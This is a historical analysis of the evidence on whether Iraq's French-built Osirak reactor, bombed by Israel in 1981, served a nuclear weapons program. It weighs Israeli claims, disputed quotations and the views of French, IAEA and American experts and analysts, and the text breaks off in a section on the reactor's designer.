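# Was Iraq's Osirak reactor part of a weapons program? The disputed evidence

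## The reactor, the raid and the question in dispute

Osirak was a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre about 25 kilometres south-south-east of Baghdad. Israeli aircraft bombed it on 7 June 1981, when it was nearly complete but not yet operating. Israel's government said Iraq meant to use it to make atomic bombs, while Iraq and France said it was for research. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses accounting, inspections and cameras ("safeguards") to check that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use, reported that Iraq had kept to its obligations.

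The raid has remained a precedent in debates over attacking nuclear sites. In late 2004, American and Israeli officials who were considering strikes on Iran's nuclear sites pointed to the raid's success, as the political scientist Dan Reiter noted in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). Jeffrey Fields returned to the raid in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (2025), after Israel had bombed another adversary's nuclear facility. But what the raid achieved depends on what Osirak was. If the reactor was central to a bomb project, Israel wrecked that project. If it was a research reactor that could not have yielded a bomb in any reasonable time, Iraq's later lack of a bomb needs some other explanation.

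### What a research reactor does

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, releasing heat and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction going at a steady rate. Power stations use the heat, while research reactors use the neutrons and remove the heat with cooling water.

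The fullest public description of Osirak is in the United Nations' *Armed Israeli Aggression Against the Iraqi Nuclear Installations and Its Grave Consequences* (1983), a study by six experts with an IAEA briefing paper attached. The General Assembly had asked for a study of an attack on installations "devoted to peaceful purposes", so the experts started by assuming an answer to the question in dispute. One of them, the American Charles Van Doren, changed his approval to an abstention after rereading the final text. The study is good evidence for the measurements it reports but not for the reactor's purpose.

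Osirak was a pool reactor. Its fuel assemblies, each about a metre long, were to stand in a grid at the bottom of an open tank of ordinary water about ten metres deep. The water cools the fuel, shields the people working above and slows the neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. Some positions in the grid hold fuel, and some hold control rods, which absorb neutrons to regulate the reaction. Others are irradiation channels, into which staff lower a sealed capsule, expose it to neutrons and take it out again. Laboratories use this method to make radioactive isotopes for hospitals, and engineers use it to test whether a metal or a fuel will survive inside a power station. Iraq was thinking of buying a power reactor at the time, and the experts listed testing and training for it among Osirak's uses. Physicists would also have led beams of neutrons out of the core into an underground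 hall for experiments.

Two materials can make a bomb, and a reactor of this kind touches both.

One bomb material is highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium enriched to at least 20% uranium-235. Osirak's fuel was 93% uranium-235, so it was suitable for a weapon even before it went into the reactor. The IAEA's "significant quantity", its rough measure of the material needed for one bomb, is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU. France had delivered about 12 kilograms of fuel by the time of the raid, less than half that amount.

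The other is plutonium, which must be manufactured. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it turns within days into plutonium-239, which splits much as uranium-235 does. Chemists must then dissolve the irradiated uranium and separate the plutonium from it. Because the material is intensely radioactive, they handle it remotely in heavily shielded rooms called hot cells. The significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms.

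A reactor that burns natural uranium makes plutonium in its own fuel, since the fuel is nearly all uranium-238. Osirak's fuel contained very little uranium-238, so the IAEA's briefing paper put the reactor's plutonium output in normal operation at practically nothing. To make plutonium in quantity, the operators would have had to add rods of natural or depleted uranium to the core or surround it with a blanket of them. The IAEA accepted that this was technically feasible. The highest estimates of how much plutonium this would have yielded each year are several times the lowest, and opinions also differ on whether inspectors would have noticed.

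This is why the same reactor can serve science or weapons. A capsule of medical isotopes and a rod of natural uranium can go into the same part of the core, and the neutrons act on both. The hot cells beside Osirak were there for examining experimental power-reactor fuel, but their shielding would also protect someone extracting plutonium. Because a visitor could not have determined the purpose from the equipment alone, the useful evidence is how much plutonium the reactor could make, what else Iraq was buying, and who would have monitored the site.

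### From the Soviet reactor to Osirak

*The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a secret US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) assessment since declassified in part, says that Iraq set up an atomic energy commission in January 1959 and that the Soviet Union agreed that August to supply a small research reactor. Reiter dates the reactor to 1968, while the UN experts say it was running in 1967. Iraq was a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) from the day it came into force in 1970, but Israel had not joined. States without nuclear weapons that join the treaty promise not to make or acquire them, and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections in Iraq began in 1973.

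Around the end of 1974, Iraqi officials opened talks with France about buying a second, much larger reactor, a gas-graphite design. Graphite slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, so such a reactor can run on natural uranium, and it produces plutonium as it runs. According to Reiter, the one Iraq wanted would have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Osiraq / Tammuz I* likens it to the reactor France had used for its own weapons, and adds that Iraq also wanted the reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. France refused to supply either the reactor or the plant.

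Iraq's request for a gas-graphite reactor and a reprocessing plant is evidence against the view that its interest was purely scientific. The request does not prove there was a bomb project, since France and Britain had also generated electricity with gas-graphite reactors, but a need for neutrons is a poor explanation for wanting both the reactor and the plant. The request is weaker evidence about Osirak, because the reactor Iraq ended up with after the refusal was a far poorer source of plutonium, and Iraq may not have wanted it for the same purpose.

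France agreed instead to sell Iraq a materials-testing reactor modelled on its own Osiris, together with a small companion reactor. The CIA dates the contract to 18 November 1975, and the parties completed the sale in 1976. The French name Osirak combines "Osiris" and "Irak". Iraq called the two reactors Tammuz-1 and Tammuz-2, after the month in which the Ba'ath party took power in 1968. Italy contracted to supply a radiochemistry laboratory in 1976 and four more facilities in 1978, including a fuel fabrication laboratory.

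By 1981, then, Tuwaitha had three reactors, one old and two new. The figures below are those of the United Nations experts.

| | Soviet reactor (IRT-2000) | Osirak (Tammuz-1) | Tammuz-2 (Isis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal power | 2 megawatts, later 5 | 40 megawatts | 0.5 megawatts |
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 10% and 36%, later up to 80% | 93% | 93% |
| Use | Isotopes, neutron physics | Materials testing, neutron beams, training for power reactors | Low-power model of Osirak's core |

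The two French reactors shared a delivery of 39 fuel elements. A water channel joined their pools, so staff could move irradiated fuel between them, or to the hot cells in between, without lifting it out of its shielding. Tammuz-2 had a copy of the more expensive reactor's core, so physicists could take measurements without tying up that reactor.

Osirak's power is a minor point of dispute, but it matters because more power means more neutrons and so, potentially, more plutonium. Reiter gives 70 megawatts, as Israel did, and the CIA gave a range of 40 to 70. The IAEA explains that 70 was the figure for the French original, and that Iraq's climate limited the Iraqi copy to 40 unless it was substantially modified. Iraq also gave 40 in the design information it provided to the agency, so 40 is the better figure to use.

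### Sabotage, two air attacks and a resolution

On 5 April 1979, three days before the reactor's core was due to leave for Iraq, intruders broke into a guarded French plant and attached explosives to it. The damage delayed delivery by two years, according to *Attack*, Time's account of the affair after the raid. Reiter places the explosion near Toulouse, while Time places it in La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon. Toulon must be right, because La Seyne is a Mediterranean port and Toulouse is far inland. French investigators suspected Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Decades later Michael Ron, an Israeli nuclear engineer, wrote in a memoir that Mossad was responsible, according to the Shafaq News report *Seeking to thwart Iraq's nuclear program Israel bombed French warehouse, book claims*.

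In June 1980 Yahia El-Meshad, the Egyptian-born head of Iraq's nuclear program, was beaten to death in a Paris hotel. The French again suspected Mossad, but the police arrested nobody. The HEU fuel reached Iraq the same month, and IAEA inspectors checked it. Iraq went to war with Iran in September, and on September 30 two Iranian Phantom jets bombed the reactor site, causing minor damage. According to FAS, the head of Israeli army intelligence had urged Iran to bomb it.

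Israel attacked eight months later, on 7 June. Eight F-16 bombers and six F-15 escorts left the Etzion base in the south at 15:55 and flew low across Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They reached Tuwaitha at about 17:35, and the bombing took less than two minutes. One bomb broke open the containment building, and another went through the hole and exploded inside. Much of the containment and the upper floor fell into the reactor tank, and the building flooded. The attack partly damaged Tammuz-2 and the hot cells but left the fuel intact. The UN experts thought rebuilding would take at least five years. The CIA thought it would take one to three, noting that many of the components below ground had little or no damage.

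The number of dead is uncertain. Iraq officially told the UN experts that three people died, including a French technician and someone killed by a bomb that exploded during the cleanup. The National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the toll at ten Iraqi soldiers and one French engineer in an introduction that Shafaq News reposted as *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021).

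The day after the raid, the Government of Israel explained it in a special announcement, preserved as *Pages 135-136 from FCO 84179* (1981). Ministers said that the reactor was intended to produce atomic bombs for use against Israel and was close to starting up, and that they had tried and failed to get other governments to stop it. They also argued that attacking a running reactor could have spread radioactivity over Baghdad. The UN experts, who had no sympathy with the raid, largely agreed about this danger. They could not exclude deaths within several kilometres in the worst case, though they thought the Israeli estimate of the consequences unlikely.

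On 19 June 1981 the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted *Resolution 487*. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. It recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and held that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards, but imposed no sanctions. According to the CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program*, Iraq had negotiated the wording directly with Washington and settled for a compromise. The United States held back a delivery of F-16s to Israel but released them within months.

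In the resolution, the Council ruled on the use of force. It made no finding about what Iraq meant to do with the reactor once it was running, although people sometimes cite the resolution as a finding that Osirak was harmless. The Council did note the IAEA's testimony that safeguards had worked satisfactorily "to date".

### A wish, an option and a program

Much of the later argument has gone wrong because people confuse three questions: whether Iraq's leaders wanted a bomb, whether this reactor could have supplied the material for one, and whether any group in Iraq was organised to build one.

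Whether Iraq's leaders wanted a bomb, whether the reactor could help make one, and whether Iraq had a weapons program are questions that need different evidence. Evidence of the wish comes from what leaders said and asked for, such as Saddam Hussein's public remark in September 1975 linking the French purchase to an Arab atomic weapon. Assessing the reactor requires physics and a knowledge of the safeguards, and the answer would be the same whatever Saddam wanted. A weapons program here means an organised effort with a political order, a staff and a budget, which should leave traces in appointments and accounts.

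A weapons option falls between the wish and the program. It is civilian capability that a state acquires partly so that its leaders can build a bomb later if they choose. An option is the hardest of the three to prove or disprove, because in its early years it looks just like an ambitious civilian program. A state can also acquire technology that is poorly suited to making a bomb. Iraq may have bought Osirak with a bomb in mind and been mistaken about what the reactor could do.

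A yes to one question therefore doesn't imply a yes to the next. Reiter, for example, calls the reactor part of Iraq's quest for a nuclear weapon but also argues that it was poorly suited to that purpose. Vague wording can obscure these distinctions. According to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021), American diplomats told their Italian counterparts in July 1979 of their "strong belief" that Iraq was pursuing a nuclear capability, but "capability" could mean either an option or a program. According to FAS, Israel claimed that Iraq was already producing bombs at Osirak, which was impossible because the reactor had never run. The announcement of 8 June instead concerned the reactor's intended purpose.

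In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer distinguishes most sharply between having the option to build a bomb and having a program to build one. She argues that the raid set off a covert weapons program "that did not previously exist". According to a summary of her findings in The National Interest article *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, Iraq's nuclear effort was drifting before the raid, building up technology that might one day have been used for a bomb without being aimed at producing one.

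CIA analysts had drawn a similar distinction in June 1983. They saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq, but judged in the same assessment that its long-range effort was probably heading for a weapons capability. The first finding is rather weak evidence for Braut-Hegghammer that Iraq had no program at the time of the raid in 1981. If she is right that the raid set off a secret program, the analysts may well have missed one that was under way when they wrote, two years later.

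## Israel's case that Osirak was a bomb project

On 8 June 1981, Israel's ministers announced that Osirak's purpose was to produce atomic bombs, "despite its camouflage". They cited sources "whose reliability is beyond any doubt" but did not identify them. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981) reproduces the announcement in full. Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued the case at a press conference on 9 June. The Foreign Ministry and Israel's Atomic Energy Commission also issued a booklet in English, *The Iraqi nuclear threat* (1981), subtitled "Why Israel had to act".

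Shlomo Nakdimon, an Israeli journalist, later gave an inside account in *Tammuz in Flames*, published in English as *First Strike*. In Israel Defense's *Operation Opera*, Rafael Ofek, a nuclear power expert and former senior analyst in Israeli intelligence, draws on Nakdimon and on an interview with Nahum Admoni, who was deputy head of Mossad at the time. Admoni led "New Era", a team of Mossad operatives, military intelligence officers and scientists from the Atomic Energy Commission.

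Much of the team's material came from telegrams and telephone calls between Baghdad and Paris. Analysts first searched the telegraph traffic for words such as "nuclear", and later for the telex numbers of the companies involved, which worked better. Early in 1980 they read a message from the site about a lost welding machine, and Ofek writes that they could have told the sender which room the machine was in.

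Israel therefore knew the building very well, but its purpose was harder to establish. Ofek describes intelligence on the layout, the thickness of the walls, the timetable and the shipment of fuel, but reports no Iraqi order to make a bomb. Israel had to infer the purpose from what Iraq bought, or tried to buy, and from what Iraqi leaders said.

### What Iraq was buying

Israeli suspicion began with the gas-graphite reactor that France had refused to sell Iraq. Ofek notes that North Korea also uses this type of reactor to make plutonium. He thinks France refused mainly because it feared the international reaction, and that Iraq took the Osiris design because it had no alternative. On this reading, Iraq wanted Osirak for the same purpose, though the reactor was less suited to it.

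If Iraq simply took what France was willing to sell, Osirak's design is poor evidence of whether Iraq wanted a bomb. The reactor's limits as a source of plutonium and its suitability for research don't rule out a weapons aim.

The second indicator was the fuel. Ofek puts the uranium in Osirak's fuel rods at about 13 kilograms and calls this close to the amount needed for a weapon, though it is only about half the IAEA's significant quantity. His argument therefore depends on later deliveries. The Congressional Research Service estimated after the raid that Osirak would need fresh fuel five or six times a year, at 12 to 15 kilograms a time. Its report, printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), also said that fresh fuel would tempt a bomb-maker because it is only slightly radioactive, so recovering its uranium would be simpler and safer than extracting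 plutonium.

Israel also cited Iraq's rejection of Caramel, the low-enriched fuel that France proposed as a substitute, as evidence of a bomb project. But Israeli experts dismissed the French proposal as a "smokescreen", partly because Caramel would not be ready until after Iraq had received the reactors and their original fuel. Iraq might also have rejected Caramel for that reason, even if it had no interest in bombs.

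The third indicator was the set of laboratories around the reactor. According to Israel Defense, a French company that specialised in separating plutonium was in charge of Osirak's hot laboratory. Iraq ordered a fuel fabrication laboratory, a materials-testing hall and a radioisotope laboratory from Italy, along with a "Technological Hall for Chemical Engineering Research", which Ofek calls a cover name for another hot laboratory. *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, also says the Italian purchases included tools for reprocessing plutonium.

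Together with Osirak, these purchases covered every step of the plutonium route, from making the uranium rods to extracting the plutonium. This is the most persuasive part of Israel's case, because a country that only wanted neutrons for research would not have needed all of these steps.

However, a country training engineers for power stations might want much of this equipment. The United Nations experts described the fuel laboratory as a training facility that could make several hundred kilograms of fuel a year. It pressed uranium oxide into pellets, sealed them in metal tubes, and cut up and redissolved defective rods. Warren Donnelly, who wrote the Congressional Research Service's report on the raid, said he had no information about the capacity of the hot cells, which would have determined how much plutonium Iraq could recover.

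Ofek's account of the Italian deal seems mistaken in saying that an Italian company began building "an additional nuclear reactor" at Tuwaitha in 1979. None of the three reactors there was Italian, and the four Italian items he then lists are all laboratories or halls.

The fourth indicator was Tuwaitha's stock of natural uranium, depleted uranium and yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore. None of the reactors there ran on these materials. *Iraq's Nuclear Interests, Programs and Options*, a 1979 CIA interagency memorandum, also reported that Iraq was exploring with France how to extract uranium from Iraqi phosphate ore and had begun to invest in uranium mines in the Central African Republic.

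Iraq had no reactor that could burn the uranium it bought, so to Israel the uranium looked like raw material for plutonium. Iraq may instead have wanted it for a power station it hoped to buy, since a state can buy ore early and pay a foreign plant to enrich it. But Iraq had not bought a power station, so the purchases were at best very early. Iraq had placed its store of natural and depleted uranium under safeguards, so it did not hide all of this material.

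Ministers said in the announcement that two European governments had helped Iraq "in return for oil", meaning that Iraq could buy what poorer states could not. An oil exporter also has less need of nuclear energy, a point the CIA memorandum makes more fully than the Israeli announcement. The memorandum finds little economic justification for the scope and direction of Iraq's nuclear effort, because Iraq was burning off natural gas that could have met its domestic energy needs for the foreseeable future and had given priority to research facilities, which would bring almost no immediate economic return.

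The London *Times* took the opposite view of oil in an editorial of 22 July 1980, calling it "entirely rational" for a growing country with ambitious industrial plans to make its oil last longer. Iran under the Shah also had grand nuclear plans despite its oil. Oil wealth alone is therefore weak evidence of a weapons program, though it makes Iraq's choice of research facilities over power stations harder to explain as energy policy.

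### How soon Iraq might have had a bomb

The announcement gave the beginning of July and the beginning of September 1981 as dates for starting the reactor, not for finishing a weapon. According to Time, Begin said at his press conference that Iraq would be able to make three to five 20-kiloton bombs "in the near future". By the IAEA's measure, that many uranium bombs would need 75 to 125 kilograms of uranium-235, at least six times what France had delivered. Iraq would therefore have needed either much more French fuel or a long period of plutonium production.

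Shai Feldman of Tel Aviv University's Institute for Strategic Studies gave a slower timetable in a preliminary assessment after the raid. According to the news agency JTA, he estimated that without the raid Iraq would have had a primitive nuclear capability by 1985 and a deliverable nuclear force by the end of the decade. He thought the raid had gained Israel perhaps three or four years, and defended it on those grounds. The *International Herald Tribune* and the *Times* had also both given 1985 as the date in the summer of 1980.

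Estimates of how soon Iraq could build a bomb varied widely because they assumed different routes to one. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995), an American military study, records forecasts from 1981 that range from one or two years to as many as ten. In the CIA memorandum, analysts thought that if Iraq seized its French fuel, it might have a bomb as early as 1981, though 1983 or 1984 was more likely. Making enough plutonium for a single weapon would require running Osirak around the clock for at least two years. These were estimates of what Iraq could do if it tried, and the same analysts thought it unlikely to try before the late 1980s.

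The prospect of an Iraqi bomb by a date such as 1985 made the threat serious but not immediate. Israel saw June 1981 as urgent because ministers thought they could no longer bomb the reactor once it started up.

### The words of Iraqi leaders

Equipment can only suggest intent, so Israel and its supporters relied heavily on quotations. The best known is a remark about an Arab atomic weapon that Saddam Hussein reportedly made in September 1975, around the time of his visit to Paris. A list that circulated in Washington after the raid quoted him as calling the acquisition of nuclear technology "the first Arab attempt towards nuclear arming" and cited the 8 September 1975 issue of *al-Usbu al-Arabi*, a Beirut magazine.

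A congressional office asked the Congressional Research Service to check the list. Its researchers, Patricia Schwarzwalder and Clyde Mark, reported on 15 June 1981, and their findings are in the record of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. They found the magazine but not the remark. The issue had an article on Saddam's visit that was mostly about relations between Iraq and France. The two paragraphs that mentioned Israel were about an agreement that Egypt and Israel had signed on 4 September.

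The remark therefore can't be attributed to that issue, but Saddam may still have made it. The list's date for another magazine interview was a week out, so it may also cite the wrong issue here. Alaa Al-Tamimi, a former official of Iraq's nuclear agency, gave the story some support in a television interview, which the media-monitoring group MEMRI summarised in *Former Iraqi Nuclear Agency Official Dr. Alaa Al-Tamimi* (2024). He recalled that Saddam had advertised in 1975 that the program was heading towards the first Arab nuclear bomb. But Al-Tamimi was speaking almost half a century later, about a remark that others had repeated for decades, so the report is plausible but should not be quoted as established.

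At his press conference, Begin relied on a different quotation, from the Baghdad newspaper *al-Thawra* of 4 October 1980. Shortly after Iran's air attack on the site, the newspaper had told Iranians not to fear the reactor because Iraq meant to use it against "the Zionist enemy". Begin asked how anyone could use electricity against an enemy, and concluded that the words must refer to an atomic bomb. In the announcement of 8 June, ministers had attributed much the same statement to Saddam.

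The sentence is not in *al-Thawra*. The editorial that the newspaper printed that day describes the reactor as built for peaceful purposes. Schwarzwalder and Mark found a similar passage in another Baghdad paper, *al-Jumhuriyah*, of the same date. Its editorial said that the reactor could not threaten Iran, because Iraqis regarded the Iranian people as brothers, but that it was a grave danger to Israel. The next sentence attributed the claim about Israel to "Begin and Zionist enemy circles". The made-up quotation presented this Iraqi summary of Israeli fears as an Iraqi threat.

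The newspaper *Davar* reported on 14 June that Israel's Foreign Ministry had told its representatives abroad to stop using the quotation. Officials could trace it only to a report by an Israeli newspaper's Arab affairs correspondent, which also had no basis. According to *Davar*, Israel's ambassador to the United Nations had based part of a planned speech to the Security Council on the quotation. JTA's *Raid on Reactor Heats Up Israel's Election Politics* (1981) reported the ministry's order on 15 June.

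The rest of the list was mixed. The researchers could not find a speech by Iraq's ambassador to Brazil or obtain a Kuwaiti newspaper of 1976. They confirmed that Saddam spoke in August 1980 of destroying Tel Aviv with bombs, though he did not mention nuclear ones. They objected that the list omitted his denials. In July 1980 he told journalists, "We have no programme concerning the manufacture of the atomic bomb." But according to the *Times* reporter Robert Fisk, Saddam implied several times at the same meeting that Arab nations would be able to use atomic weapons.

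The check weakened one quotation only slightly. In 1977 Naim Haddad, a senior member of Iraq's Revolutionary Command Council, told a meeting of the Arab League, "The Arabs must get an atom bomb." The researchers noted that he was responding to reports that Israel might already have nuclear weapons, which the list had left out. That context provides a motive but hardly makes the statement less serious. However, Haddad was speaking of the Arabs in general, not of Osirak.

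### The chamber under the reactor

On 10 June, three days after the raid, Begin said that Israeli aircraft had also destroyed a secret installation 40 yards underground, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Begin says raid destroyed secret installation, too*. He said the Iraqis had developed it to escape detection by the IAEA. Time gives the depth as 132 feet and reports that Begin changed it to 13.2 feet the next day. These depths are about 40 metres and 4 metres, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. The IAEA and the French designers denied that a secret room existed at any depth.

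There was an underground hall for neutron-beam experiments, and Time suggested that Begin meant this "guide chamber". The United Nations experts reported that it was outside the containment building and level with the core. Its roof was 0.6 metres of concrete under 1.2 metres of earth, which fits Begin's second figure far better than his first. The hall had a bridge crane for moving equipment, but no major apparatus had yet arrived. A bomb destroyed the hall, and a scientist working there survived.

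A hall for neutron beams would also have been a poor place to make plutonium, because few neutrons reach it. Uranium inside or beside the core would absorb far more. The Israeli newspaper *Maariv* reported that Israeli military experts had no information to support Begin's claim of a secret installation, according to JTA. These experts had good reason to know the building, since the air force had used its drawings and measurements to plan the bombing.

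### What remains of the case

Israel's case does not depend much on the secret chamber, because Israel had decided on the raid for other reasons and Begin raised the chamber only afterwards. Losing the *al-Thawra* quotation does more damage, because ministers offered Saddam's supposed words as their evidence that Israel was the target. Without the quotation, that claim rests on Iraq's general hostility. Iraq had refused to recognise Israel, and Saddam had talked of bombing Tel Aviv, but neither fact shows what he meant to do with Osirak.

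The evidence from Iraq's purchases does not depend on either claim, and governments with no wish to justify the raid also found the purchases alarming. Eleven days after the attack, Walter Stoessel, the acting US Secretary of State, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that Washington condemned it but had "serious misgivings" about where Iraq's nuclear program was heading. In his view, the facility could have given Iraq the ability to build atomic weapons if Iraq had added "other elements".

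The CIA memorandum is a better test because analysts wrote it before anyone had a bombing to defend or condemn. They considered much the same evidence as Israel: the technology, the uranium, Iraq's regional ambitions and its leaders' declared intention to match Israel's nuclear capabilities. They concluded that Iraq had at least decided to put itself in a position to build nuclear weapons. They had no hard evidence that it had decided to acquire them, and they thought the wide range of its purchases might mean that it had no fixed plan. They called their judgments "largely speculative" in the foreword.

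The Israeli case still supports the claim that Iraq was seeking a weapons option. The list of purchases is not enough to show that Osirak itself existed to make bombs, and the American analysts doubted that it did. They expected Iraq to prefer slow, covert weapons research under cover of its civilian program, and to divert the French fuel or misuse the safeguarded reactors only as a last resort, because it could do neither without being conspicuous. During the Gulf crisis of 1990, Israeli officials restated their case in the Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*, still holding that Osirak would by then have produced enough plutonium for nuclear weapons. Quotations from Saddam can't settle that claim, because it depends on physics and inspection.

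## The case that Osirak was a research reactor unfit for bombs

France, Iraq and the IAEA's leadership all rejected Israel's account of Osirak. So did Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who visited the bombed reactor in 1982 and still defended that view thirty years later. They argued that the reactor suited the research Iraq said it wanted to do and was a poor source of plutonium. They also held that Iraq could not have misused it without French technicians or IAEA inspectors finding out.

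This case is compatible with Saddam Hussein wanting a bomb. In 2006 the Institute for Public Accuracy, an American organisation that puts journalists in touch with experts, released a statement in which Wilson said that Saddam "would clearly have liked a nuclear bomb if he could have had one". But Wilson thought the controls on the reactor were enough to stop him. Hostile quotations from Saddam, even if genuine, therefore do little to weaken the argument. Wilson also made the bolder claim that Iraq's whole nuclear program before 1981 was peaceful, but his argument about the reactor doesn't depend on it.

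### What scientists would have done with it

Tuwaitha already had a working Soviet research reactor, so anyone arguing that Osirak was meant for research has to explain why Iraq wanted another. According to the United Nations experts, staff used the Soviet reactor to make isotopes, trace radioactive substances through soil, and study crystals with a computer-controlled neutron spectrometer. They ran some projects jointly with foreign research centres and the IAEA, and published most of that joint work.

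The old reactor produced too few neutrons for some research. Physicists measure a reactor's usefulness by its flux, the number of neutrons that cross a given area each second. In a beam experiment, only a small share of the neutrons scatter off the sample into the detector, so a weak beam can make a measurement too slow to be practical. The experts wrote that some experiments become uncompetitive or impossible at low flux. Osirak would have provided a much higher flux and more room for equipment.

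A tank of heavy water stood on one side of Osirak's core, with a small vessel of liquid hydrogen inside it. Neutrons leaving the core would have slowed in the heavy water, which absorbs very few of them, and slowed further in the hydrogen, at about −253 °C. These "cold" neutrons have longer wavelengths than ordinary reactor neutrons, which makes them useful for studying large molecules. A beam of them was to run to the underground hall, where physicists could work out the positions of atoms in a crystal from how the crystal scattered the neutrons. They could also have used polarised neutrons, whose spins point the same way, to study magnetism.

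The opposite side of the core was for engineering and had space for a test loop. In this closed circuit, engineers could expose short sections of fuel to conditions like those in a pressurised-water reactor, the type of power station Iraq was thinking of buying. The Soviet reactor had no facilities for engineering tests or training of this kind.

The cold-neutron equipment is some of the best evidence for the research case. It would have done little to help make a bomb, so a government interested only in plutonium would have had little reason to buy it, except as an expensive cover. The equipment may even have reduced the reactor's power. Reiter, citing Wilson and the IAEA official Hans Gruemm, writes that the heavy-water tank limited a 70-megawatt design to 40 megawatts. The IAEA's briefing paper attributes the limit to Iraq's climate instead, and both may have contributed.

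The experts are a weaker source on Iraq's plans for the reactor. They thanked the Iraqi government for information and material, so some of what they wrote about those plans probably came from Iraq.

### What the suppliers said

Michel Pecqueur, the head of the French Atomic Energy Commission, said after the raid that Iraq could not have put Osirak to military use in the foreseeable future. According to JTA's *Head of French Atomic Agency Says Iraq Could Not Have Used Reactor*, he based this on an agreement that gave France control of the reactor for ten years from 1979. Iraq would have had to dismiss the French staff before it could make bomb material, and France would then have stopped supplying fuel.

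Pecqueur claimed that France would have prevented misuse of the reactor, but he accepted that misuse was physically possible. According to Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated*, he granted that Iraq could obtain a "significant quantity" of plutonium by irradiating uranium in the reactor and extracting the plutonium in the Italian-built hot cell. It is unclear whether he meant the IAEA's definition, 8 kilograms, or was using the words loosely. He added that Iraqi technicians would find the process difficult and that France could easily detect it.

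Umberto Colombo, the chairman of Italy's Nuclear Energy Commission, disagreed with him about the laboratory. He told reporters that it was "absolutely impossible" to make plutonium for bombs with the facilities Italy was supplying, since tangible amounts would require extra equipment and technology. His assurance held only as long as Iraq lacked that equipment. Walter Stoessel was referring to much the same gap in Iraq's equipment when he warned the Senate about "other elements".

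Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's director-general, also relied on supervision, saying that inspectors or French technicians would very probably detect any secret work. Some later evidence suggests that the suppliers' confidence was more than a public front. Daragahi (2021), in *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor*, reported on declassified American documents that strongly suggest the European builders had already secretly contained Iraq's nuclear ambitions. But the French agreement was due to end in 1989, so an argument that depends on it gives little reassurance about later years.

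France and Italy had sold the equipment, so they had an obvious interest in defending the sale. Alfred Kastler, a French Nobel laureate in physics and a prominent friend of Israel, is a more independent witness. He looked into the deliveries at the request of Jewish Renewal, a militant group. According to JTA's *Nobel Prize Winner Denies Nuclear Material France Sold Iraq Could Be Used*, he wrote to the newspaper *Le Monde* that military use of the reactor and the 12 kilograms of uranium seemed "out of the question".

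### Wilson's visit and his article in *Nature*

Wilson had the background to judge a reactor. He had led an upgrade of Harvard's proton cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and studied nuclear power safety (*Noted Harvard physicist Richard Wilson dies at 92*, Harvard Gazette, 2018). He visited Tuwaitha in December 1982, eighteen months after the raid, and published "A Visit to the Bombed Nuclear Reactor at Tuwaitha, Iraq" in *Nature* on 31 March 1983.

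He visually inspected a partly ruined building in which the hot cells and the small companion reactor were still standing. A physicist could learn a good deal from the site's layout, but he could not watch the reactor run.

Florence Meney, in *Physicist calls Iraqi effort to make A-arms unlikely*, summarised the article for The Christian Science Monitor. Wilson had found no indication that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. He judged that "Tammuz 2" was unsuitable for making enough plutonium for them, and estimated that Iraq would need another nine years to develop a weapon if it wanted one. Reiter notes that Wilson used "Tammuz 2" for the larger reactor, Osirak, although most sources use the name for its small companion. If Wilson had meant the smaller reactor, his verdict on plutonium would be almost worthless.

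Wilson's failure to find weapons work at Tuwaitha deserves little weight. In his 2006 statement, he said that Saddam had asked the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar to start a secret bomb program in July 1981. If that is right, the program was already seventeen months old when Wilson visited and saw no sign of it. His judgement of the reactor is much stronger evidence, because he based it on something he could examine.

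Wilson's estimates also varied. In 1983 he estimated that developing a weapon would take nine years, starting from that year with Osirak in ruins. In a 2003 speech he said that collecting enough plutonium for a weapon with Osirak would have taken "decades, not years". The estimates seem to contradict each other, but they may be for different things, since the later one covered only plutonium from Osirak and Meney does not specify where the bomb material in the earlier one would have come from. If the nine years assumed plutonium from a rebuilt Osirak, Wilson had revised his estimate drastically, but he could have held both views at once if they assumed enriched uranium.

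Wilson's "decades" is at the far end of the range of estimates. Reiter cites a Congressional Research Service estimate of 10 to 30 years for one warhead, which gives Wilson some support. But he also reports a French estimate of about 4 kilograms of plutonium a year, and at that rate Osirak would have produced the IAEA's significant quantity in two years. Wilson was no more cautious in 2012, when he told *The Guardian*, "I challenge any scientist in the world to show me how" Iraq could have developed a weapon at Osirak. Pecqueur had outlined a way in 1981, although he was confident that France would have stopped it.

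### Yves Girard and the copied design

In a letter to *The Atlantic* in March 2005, Wilson wrote that Osirak was "explicitly designed by the French engineer Yves Girard to be unsuitable for making bombs" and that this had been obvious to him when he visited.

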